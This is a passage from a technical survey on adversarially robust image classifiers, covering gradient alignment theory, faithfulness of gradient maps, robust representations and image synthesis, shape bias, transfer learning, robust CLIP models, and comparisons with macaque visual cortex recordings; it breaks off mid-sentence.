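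$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Directions with small variance contribute the most. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, which is when the two measures of distance agree.

Theorem 2 describes what robust training learns. The estimated mean stays correct, but the covariance becomes

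$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where λ falls as the budget ε grows. With no attacker, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives back $\Sigma_*$. As the budget grows, the identity matrix $I$, which represents the attacker's ℓ2 measure, makes up more of the blend. (The proof covers budgets up to some limit, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact in high dimensions.)

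By Theorem 3, the gradient of the robust classifier aligns better with the line joining the two class means than the standard classifier's does, when each is measured at its worst case over all possible means. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee better alignment for every pair of classes.

In a two-dimensional example, let $x_1$ have mean $\pm2$ and standard deviation 1, and let $x_2$ have mean $\pm0.2$ and standard deviation 0.1, with the signs set by the class. The two features separate the classes equally well, because each mean is two standard deviations from zero. But an attacker can cancel the average evidence in $x_2$ by changing it by 0.2, and must change $x_1$ by 2 to do the same. Ordinary training gives the weights $(2, 20)$, so the gradient points almost entirely along $x_2$, the more fragile feature.

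| Budget ε | Learned standard deviation of $x_1$ | Learned standard deviation of $x_2$ | Angle between gradient and line joining the means | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 79° | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 63° | 99.3% |
| 0.285 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 35° | 98.5% |

Robust training treats $x_2$ as noisier than it is and so relies on it less. Against an ℓ2 attack of length 0.285, the ordinary classifier has 79% accuracy and the classifier in the last row has 96%. The example reproduces both the loss of standard accuracy and the better-aligned gradient, and both result from the reduced reliance on $x_2$.

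A linear classifier has the same gradient direction for every input. The model can therefore explain why a robust gradient points from the average truck towards the average frog, but not why the gradient for a particular photograph follows the outline of the dog in it, which was the observation that needed explaining.

### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation that does apply image by image. Like the dimpled manifold model, it assumes that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all pixel values. Any small change to a photograph is the sum of an on-manifold part, which runs along the surface and leads to another plausible image, and an off-manifold part, which is at right angles to the surface.

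They call a model $f$ off-manifold robust, to a degree ρ, if the off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$ of random noise $u$ causes only a small share of the noise's total effect:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

Their first theorem shows that, for vanishingly small noise, this is equivalent to the off-manifold part of the input gradient making up at most a share ρ of the gradient's squared length. Tiny noise changes the output by its inner product with the gradient, so noise of standard deviation σ has a mean squared effect of $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, and the off-manifold part of the noise has a mean squared effect of $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The two conditions are therefore nearly equivalent by definition, and the interesting question is which networks satisfy them.

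The second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which assigns every class its true probability. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They prove that the optimal classifier's gradients lie on the signal manifold, because changing the background doesn't change the probability of "cat". They hypothesise that gradients look aligned to people exactly when the gradients lie on this manifold. If the background helps to predict the class, the whole image is signal, and even the optimal classifier's gradient would highlight all of it.

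An ℓ2 budget treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why robust training should favour directions along the data manifold. One proposed explanation is that the classification loss treats them differently. A network has to stay sensitive to on-manifold changes to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity raises the loss. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not, so a robustness penalty removes it first. This explanation was proposed without a rigorous proof and was tested on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

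They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it, and measured how much random steps along the surface and off it changed each classifier's output. To score alignment, they compared the input gradient with a diffusion model's score, the direction that makes an image more probable for its class. The comparison used LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the activations of AlexNet that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training all produced the same sequence as the strength of the training increased:

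| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | Still good | Most similar to the diffusion model's score |
| Excessive robustness | Very low | Low | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

More robustness therefore improves the gradients only up to a point. Beyond that point, the network stops responding to differences that separate the classes, its accuracy falls, and its gradients lose their resemblance to objects. The same decline appeared on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

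A high alignment score does not show that people find a classifier's gradients meaningful. A diffusion model's score points along the data manifold, so gradients that stay near that manifold will resemble it almost by construction. The diffusion model's score also covers the background, so it cannot separate signal from distractor. Srinivas and colleagues tested whether classifiers separate the two by adding an irrelevant letter A to MNIST digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

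*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) complicates the manifold account. It examines a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. In ordinary networks, the main directions of this set overlap with the main directions of variation in natural images no more than chance would predict. In the most robust networks, the overlap is only slightly greater. This doesn't contradict the findings of Srinivas and colleagues, because they measured gradients at real photographs, and a class region also contains vast numbers of inputs that no camera would produce. But it suggests that a robust network's gradient may follow the manifold of natural images near a photograph while the network still accepts a great many inputs far from that manifold.

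### Whether a clear map is a faithful one

People often use gradient maps to explain a network's decisions, assuming that the brightest pixels are the ones the network relied on. A map can look right even when that assumption is false. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights or training labels and checked whether the maps changed. Plain input gradients passed the test, but several methods that modify or average gradients to get cleaner pictures gave much the same maps as before, so those maps revealed little about the network.

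A second worry is that gradients can be partly arbitrary. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier's gradients to guide an image generator, cites a 2021 result of Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same quantity $v\cdot x$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the image $v$ to the gradient of every logit.

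According to *Correcting Flows*, robust classifiers resist such manipulation because adversarial training depends on their gradients. But this trick would work equally well on a robust network, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged on attacked images too. It doesn't change the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The maps of Tsipras and colleagues showed the loss gradient, whereas many explanation methods use logits.

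Shah and colleagues tested whether large gradients mark useful pixels. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked share of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked share. They trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

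For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget used in training. However, the pattern of kept pixels also carries information. If a robust gradient traces the outline of a frog, a new network could recognise the frog from the shape of the mask alone.

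Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in a photograph, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset of images made of two blocks stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other holds a square crossed by diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers, so they evidently relied on the digit. The gradients of the robust networks highlighted only the digit, while those of the ordinary networks also highlighted the square.

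When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients were also correct. Shah and colleagues concluded that an ordinary network's gradient marks the places where useful features appear in other images as well as in the current one. They call this feature leakage. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset, where the gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in all other blocks.

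A simple example shows how robustness to a perturbation budget can fix this. Suppose that one of five inputs, chosen at random, equals the label $\pm1$ and the others are zero. Adding up all five always gives the right answer, and the gradient is the same for each input. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A rule that ignores any input of size 0.35 or less still gives the right answer under this attack, because the signal keeps a size of at least 0.65 and the other four inputs are ignored. Its gradient is nonzero only at the input that holds the signal. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of data and found that a network robust to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the correct input.

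The leaky gradient correctly shows that an ordinary network responds to a faint digit drawn over the square. But a gradient measures responses to small changes, so it doesn't necessarily show which pixels produced the answer. A robust network's gradient comes closer to showing this, because training has removed many of the responses to faint changes. On this evidence, clear gradients from a robust network are also more faithful, though BlockMNIST is a much easier task than recognising photographs.

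That conclusion doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Cleaning up the map would hide some of what the network uses. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains a classifier's answer by searching for edits to the image that would change that answer, and uses adversarially trained networks to steer the search towards edits that make sense to people. If the classifier is an ordinary one, the search may miss the invisible patterns that would change its answer most easily.

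## What robust representations contain

An input gradient describes how a network responds to small changes around one image. To find out what a network retains of the whole image, researchers study its representation, which in a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 activations. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) compared the representations of ordinary ResNet-50s with those of adversarially trained ones (ℓ2 budget of 3), mostly on Restricted ImageNet.

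### Inverting a representation

Inversion changes the pixels of one photograph, the source, until a network represents it almost the same way as another, the target. Ilyas and colleagues used this search to build their robust training set. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 10,000 gradient steps with almost no limit on how much the pixels could change. As in the earlier experiment, inverting a robust network produced an image that looked like the target, while inverting an ordinary one often left the image looking like the source. The robust network's images resembled the target whichever photograph the search started from, though they did not match it in every detail.

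An ordinary network can give a picture of a dog and a picture of a bird nearly the same representation, so the distance between its representations is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. In the robust network, the images that the search brought close together in representation also looked alike. Engstrom and colleagues measured the difference by limiting the ℓ2 length of the pixel change and recording how near the search could get to the target's representation. The search could match the target closely in the ordinary network without moving far from the source, but in the robust network it needed a limit much larger than the limit used in its training.

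Robustness explains part of this. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the representation by at most $s$, then reaching a representation at distance $D$ takes a pixel change of length at least $D/s$. When $s$ is small, the search therefore has to change the picture a lot. But that change could be static, and nothing in the training objective requires it to look like the target. The objective also doesn't cover images far from the training photographs, which the search passes through.

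Robust representations also contain more information than their task requires. When robust networks were trained only on the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet, inverting their representations still produced recognisable versions of photographs from other ImageNet classes, and even of structured random patterns. Engstrom and colleagues also averaged the representations of two photographs and inverted the result, which produced a plausible intermediate image. Averaging the pixels instead produces two faint images overlaid on each other.

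A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many images must share any given list of 2,048 activations. Each search finds only one of them, and a robust network may still give some unrecognisable images the same representation as a picture of a dog. Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, while later experiments with model metamers tested it with human participants under controlled conditions.

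Something similar seems to hold for text. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues adversarially trained the text encoder of CLIP, a model that links images to captions. They found that text was easier to reconstruct from this encoder's representations than from the ordinary encoder's.

### Single units and feature editing

To find out what individual activations respond to, the same team started from a photograph or from noise and changed the pixels to make one activation as large as possible. In an ordinary network, the activation rises easily, but the image barely changes or fills with patterns that mean nothing to people. In a robust network, different starting images acquire the same recognisable feature, such as stripes. The test photographs that produce the largest activation also contain that feature, so it isn't only a product of the pixel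 changes.

Robust networks produce clear pictures without added constraints. Earlier researchers obtained clearer pictures from ordinary networks by adding constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search. These constraints favour natural-looking pictures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network.

The search can also edit photographs if it is stopped early. Engstrom and colleagues stopped once the chosen activation exceeded all the others, which added stripes or red limbs to an animal and left the rest of the photograph recognisable. They showed randomly chosen units as well as selected ones, but did not count how many of the 2,048 units have a meaning that people would agree on.

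### Making images with one classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to generate whole images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of its training images and sampled a blur of colour from it. They then ran PGD on the blur to raise the class's score. On ImageNet, they took 60 steps and kept the image within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the blur. They compared the results with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time.

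| Measure | Real training images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |
| Inception Score, ImageNet (higher is better) | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance, ImageNet (lower is better) | – | 7.4 | 36.0 |

The Inception Score is high if a separate classifier confidently assigns the images to a wide range of classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares that classifier's activations on generated and real images. On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on Fréchet Inception Distance. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to transferability. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other classifiers and so raise the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore the fairer measure here, and by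 that measure the generated images were far from matching real photographs.

Small changes to the objective produced tools for other image tasks. To fill in a missing patch, the team raised the score of the correct class and penalised changes outside the patch. To enlarge a small picture, they raised the class score while staying close to the enlarged original. The results were sharper than ordinary bicubic enlargements but only slightly closer to the true photographs (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 against 21.30, or roughly 5% less squared error). To turn horses into zebras, they trained a robust classifier on just those two sets of photographs and followed its gradient.

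The horse classifier also shows how the method can fail. When the team trained it with an ℓ∞ budget, it seemed to associate horses with blue skies, and the zebra pictures did not turn into plausible horses. The visible patterns a robust classifier uses need not belong to the object. A robust classifier need not be very accurate either, since the ImageNet network that made these pictures was only 45% accurate.

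Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs like BigGAN, and later work mostly combines robust classifiers with a separate generator. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) trains a second network to turn robust representations back into images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) relies on a diffusion model for realism, uses a robust classifier's gradients only to steer it towards a class, and reports better images than an ordinary classifier gives.

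### Shape and texture

Shape is the kind of recognisable feature that researchers have tested most. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and ordinary ImageNet networks sorted them into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The network's preference for texture, called texture bias, depends on the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the surface of a random painting, chose the shape 81% of the time.

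Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training has a similar effect. They trained ResNet-18s on several datasets, altered the test images that each network had classified correctly, and measured how many it still got right. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, an ordinary network still got 16.8% right when the pictures were repainted in other styles, and adversarially trained networks got 20% to 23%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network got 7.3% and the adversarially trained ones 15% to 21%. When Zhang and Zhu cut the pictures into a few tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the shape but keeps much of the texture, the adversarially trained networks usually lost more accuracy than the ordinary one.

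The largest effect concerned fine detail. On Caltech-256 images that kept only the low frequencies, the ordinary network retained 15.8% and an adversarially trained one retained 71.1%. On images that kept only the high frequencies, the ordinary network retained 16.5% and the adversarially trained one 3.6%. Texture is mostly fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail will depend less on texture even if it has learned nothing about object shapes.

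Geirhos and colleagues found that networks that learned shape from Stylized-ImageNet withstood nearly every distortion better than ordinary networks, but did worse when high frequencies were removed. Learning shape brings little adversarial robustness, however. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50s with three steps of PGD at a budget of 3/16. The network trained on stylised images alone kept 25.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 34.7% for one trained on ordinary photographs and 38.5% for one trained on both. Part of the gap between the first two exists before any attack, because networks trained only on stylised images are less accurate on ordinary photographs.

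The evidence that robust networks represent shape internally is also mixed. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that their hidden neurons are neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased, and mostly detect low-level features. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained network with networks trained on images that imitate how a child's vision develops. The adversarially trained network chose shape less often than those networks and far less often than people. It also grouped images mainly by scene, as an ordinary network did, whereas the developmentally trained networks grouped them by shape.

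The test has drawn criticism. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every network it tested showed a stronger preference for shape as the background texture became less prominent. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the measurement. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and concluded that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. If they are right, adversarial training can't be correcting a general preference for texture, although it may still change which details a network uses.

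### The frequencies that matter to people

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared 76 networks with 14 people without relying on conflicting cues. They added noise to greyscale photographs in one narrow frequency band at a time and measured how much noise in each band cut accuracy to 50%. The bands where a little noise greatly reduces accuracy form a person's or network's "channel".

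The human channel is one octave wide, so its upper frequency is about twice its lower one. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves (a 63-fold range of frequencies), for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Across ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget, more robust networks tended to have wider channels, though the widening apparently stopped beyond a budget of 1 (the series went up to 5). Noise that people barely notice can therefore disrupt a robust network, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised errors at the lowest frequencies.

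Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a stronger preference for shape, and people had both the narrowest channel and the strongest preference. Adversarial training widens the channel, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes networks generally more human-like. However, adding noise to a band and removing that band are different tests, and Subramanian and colleagues note that they give different results in people.

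*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested the suggestion that narrowing a network's spatial-frequency channel might make it more robust. Networks trained to depend on the band of frequencies that people use became less robust to adversarial attacks. Depending on very low frequencies helped a little, but combining the two did not make up for the loss. Relying on the same frequencies as people seems to be a separate property from resisting small perturbations.

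### Starting points for other tasks

If robust representations capture visible content better, they should be useful for tasks other than the one the network was trained on. Researchers test this with transfer learning. They train a network on ImageNet, then either fit a new linear classifier to its fixed representation or continue training all its weights on the new task. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, which would put robust networks at a disadvantage because they tend to be less accurate.

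*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and standard networks on 12 datasets, using the best architecture for each kind and the best perturbation budget for the robust ones. The table gives accuracy on some of these datasets.

| Dataset | Fixed representation, ordinary | Fixed representation, robust | All weights retrained, ordinary | All weights retrained, robust |
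|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

Across all 12 datasets, the robust networks gained an average of 5.2 percentage points with a fixed representation and 0.8 points when all weights were retrained. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the 5.2-point gain. The best robust network was also a better starting point than the ordinary one for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

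Among six equally robust network designs, all trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy almost perfectly. Robustness also improves CIFAR-10 accuracy separately from ImageNet accuracy. One of these networks had 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet and reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network with 77.3% on ImageNet reached 97.5%.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image size explained the gap. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 224 pixels a side turns each pixel into 49, which multiplies the ℓ2 length of any difference between two pictures by about 7. A budget of 3 on the enlarged picture corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, too little to hide the differences between a cat and a dog. On a picture that was already large, the same budget can erase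 the fine markings that distinguish two kinds of aircraft. When they shrank every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged it again, all of them behaved like CIFAR.

The largest gains in transfer come from images without fine detail, where an ordinary network's reliance on such detail doesn't help. On other images, the best perturbation budgets are so small that the networks are only slightly robust. A preference for shape doesn't seem to cause these gains, because networks trained on stylised images transferred less well than robust ones on every dataset compared.

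Utrera and colleagues found that adversarial training improved transfer more when the new task had few labelled images. They trained one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50s on ImageNet, then adapted them to six datasets using between 100 and 25,600 images. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 did best. It gained most on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet. Training with random noise of the same size also helped, but less than training with attacks.

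They also estimated which training images most influenced each answer after adapting the networks to CIFAR-10 with 3,200 images. The most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one, although their accuracies differed by only about five points. The robust network's answers apparently depend more on training images of the same class.

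Transfer also depends on the perturbation budget and norm. Utrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues in which a network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 transferred worse to both CIFAR datasets than an ordinarily trained one. In Utrera and colleagues' own tests, networks trained with ℓ2 perturbations transferred better than those trained with ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Robust vision-language models

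Much of computer vision now starts from CLIP and similar models instead of ImageNet classifiers. CLIP is trained on web images and their captions to give an image and its matching text similar representations. It can then classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by finding the class name whose representation is closest to the image's. Chatbots that accept images often use CLIP's image encoder.

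Adversarial training greatly reduces such models' performance on unmodified inputs if it comes late. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports this loss in earlier attempts, which briefly fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. The paper's own model trains on attacked images from the start and keeps CLIP's zero-shot ability while becoming much more robust. The benefit carries over to chatbots built on it.

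*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested robust image classifiers that earlier work had not explored for tasks combining images and language. It fitted a linear map from each classifier's representation to CLIP's and then measured zero-shot accuracy. The largest classifiers, which Wang and colleagues had trained on over a billion web images and the accompanying text, kept much of CLIP's accuracy. Medium-sized classifiers trained on ImageNet alone, without text, performed poorly. A robust representation can therefore contain much the same information as CLIP's, but the comparison does not separate the effect of training on text from those of model size and amount of data.

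*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust and ordinary versions of CLIP on unusual natural images, and the robust version did worse in most cases. The tasks were classification, marking out regions of an image and answering questions about pictures.

These studies compare robust models with ordinary CLIP, whereas the 2020 studies compared networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The newer results therefore limit the earlier one without contradicting it. With web-scale training, the best robust encoders perform about as well as ordinary ones on unmodified images, and the advantage that Salman and colleagues found has not reappeared.

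## Robust networks as models of the primate visual system

Robust networks produce pictures that people recognise, but this doesn't show that the networks process images as a brain does. Most research comparing networks with recordings from neurons concerns two areas of the macaque brain. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond to simple local features such as edges and bars. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) lies several stages later, and its neurons respond to complex features of objects, such as faces and hands.

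### Scoring a network against recordings

Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. For each recorded site in the brain, they fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations that best reproduces the site's responses. They then use the weights to predict responses to held-out images and correlate the predictions with the measurements. They usually do this for several layers and keep the one that predicts best.

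A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict its responses with a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by showing some images many times and measuring how well the responses agree.

For example, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used recordings from two macaques viewing 22,248 photographs of objects. It kept the 298 IT channels that responded consistently to about 30 repeats of 100 test images. For each of 162 networks, a regression was trained to predict each channel's response on four-fifths of the photographs and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The median noise ceilings were 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other, so a network whose predictions correlated at 0.5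 with the responses would reach about 70% of the attainable correlation in the first monkey and 60% in the second.

The test is lenient, because a weighted sum of thousands of activations can often predict a neuron well even if few of the network's features resemble the neuron's. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks with very different designs and training scored within 0.1 of one another in predicting high-level visual cortex.

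### Building brain data into networks

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues tested whether a more brain-like network would also be more robust. Their VOneNets are ordinary image classifiers with a fixed model of V1 in place of the first layer. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this front end as working in three steps.

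1. It compares each part of the image with a bank of Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade out at the edges. The program draws their orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from the distributions that neuroscientists have measured in V1.
2. It passes the results through two nonlinear rules modelled on V1's simple and complex cells, with 256 channels for each.
3. It adds random noise that resembles the variability of real neurons.

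Training adjusts only the layers after the front end. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the resulting gain in adversarial robustness remarkable, and the networks achieved it without training on attacked images. The noise makes the gain harder to measure because a single gradient computed through a noisy network gives an attacker an unreliable direction. A fair test has to average the gradient over many random runs.

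Ignoring fine detail can't fully explain the gain because, according to the same survey, removing the high-frequency filters makes the network more robust to blur but less robust to attacks that use its gradients. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the front end helps only if its filters match those of real V1 neurons, so a generic bank of edge detectors would not be enough.

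Other researchers train a network to recognise objects and, at the same time, to make one of its layers resemble recorded activity in a brain area. Dapello and colleagues did this with macaque IT in 2022. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* summarises the outcome as higher adversarial robustness and closer agreement with human behaviour.

How much robustness a network gains from alignment with brain data depends on the brain area. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* fitted a network's penultimate layer to different regions of the human ventral stream, the pathway that runs from V1 towards the areas that recognise objects. Accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, summed over a range of ℓ∞ budgets, rose steadily as the region moved up the pathway. The procedure was the same for every region, so the gain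 can't come merely from giving the network a second task. *Monkey upload*, which aligns several stages of a network with macaque recordings, suggests a reason to look beyond V1, whose neurons are so sensitive to slight changes in an image that their responses are a noisy guide for training.

Brain data therefore seem to contain information that makes networks harder to fool. But the leading networks on RobustBench became robust through adversarial training on images, without any brain data.

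### Do robust networks predict neurons better?

If brain-like training makes networks more robust, robust training might also make them more brain-like, and this appears to be true for V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predicted macaque V1 responses better than ordinary ones in both network designs it tested (p < 0.01 for each). Their units also preferred coarse or fine detail in proportions closer to those of V1 neurons. Their eigenspectra were closer to V1's as well. An eigenspectrum describes how the variation in a population's responses is spread over its dimensions, from the most variable to the least. If fine-grained dimensions carry a lot of the variation, a tiny change to the image can change the response greatly.

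The evidence for IT and for the human visual cortex is mixed. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared several measures of how well networks cope with unfamiliar images, and only adversarial robustness predicted how accurately a network would account for neural responses to naturalistic images. By contrast, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made models of human brain scans more robust but less accurate.

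*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity* avoids the flexible regression. It uses each system's activity to decide between two categories, then correlates the strength of those decisions between systems, image by image. Adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another on this measure, but they were no closer to macaque V4 (an area between V1 and IT) and IT than other networks.

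The strongest evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy does not by itself produce better models of inferotemporal cortex (IT) comes from Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. Earlier researchers had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also predicted IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.92. But when Linsley and colleagues looked at 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public platform for scoring networks against brain recordings, they found that as ImageNet accuracy rose over the years, predictions of IT responses got worse in all three IT datasets.

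They then tested 135 networks on recordings from monkeys that had fixated many points in each photograph, so the responses mapped which parts of the picture drove the neurons. The trade-off appeared again. A ConvNext with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the responses as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. Fifteen of the networks had been trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks, but this made no difference. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and the surroundings in which faces usually appear, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks, and of an adversarially trained ResNet, responded strongly to the background.

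Training with human data did help. Linsley and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss that forces a network's gradient map to match maps of the image regions that people find important, which exist for 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The six networks trained this way beat the best of the others on all three sets of neurons. Matching the regions people use apparently helped in a way that the sensible-looking gradients of robust networks did not.

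The recordings are limited evidence for such a general conclusion. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the neurons came from patches of IT that researchers had located by their response to faces. The Brain-Score results use other images and show the same trend among networks in general, but the finding about robust networks comes from these recordings.

### Attacking neurons in IT

All these scores describe responses to unperturbed images, so they don't measure whether biological neurons resist adversarial perturbations. For a long time, it seemed obvious that the neurons did. In *Is neuroscience the key to protecting AI from adversarial attacks?* (TechTalks, 2020), David Cox, one of the researchers behind VOneNet, said that images that fool deep networks "would never fool our own visual systems".

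Nobody had properly tested how robust biological neurons are to adversarial attacks, because these attacks use a network's gradients and a brain doesn't supply any. Random perturbations are a poor substitute. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a network to stand in for the neurons, so that they could use its gradients instead.

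1. They took a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training (ℓ2 budget of 2) and connected one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one for each recording site in a macaque's IT.
2. For each site and photograph, they ran PGD on this model to find the perturbation that would raise or lower the predicted response the most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
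4. They retrained the whole model on these responses and repeated the process the next day with new photographs, for six days.

To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues measured how far a perturbation can move a response $r_i$, and divided that by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the response across ordinary photographs:

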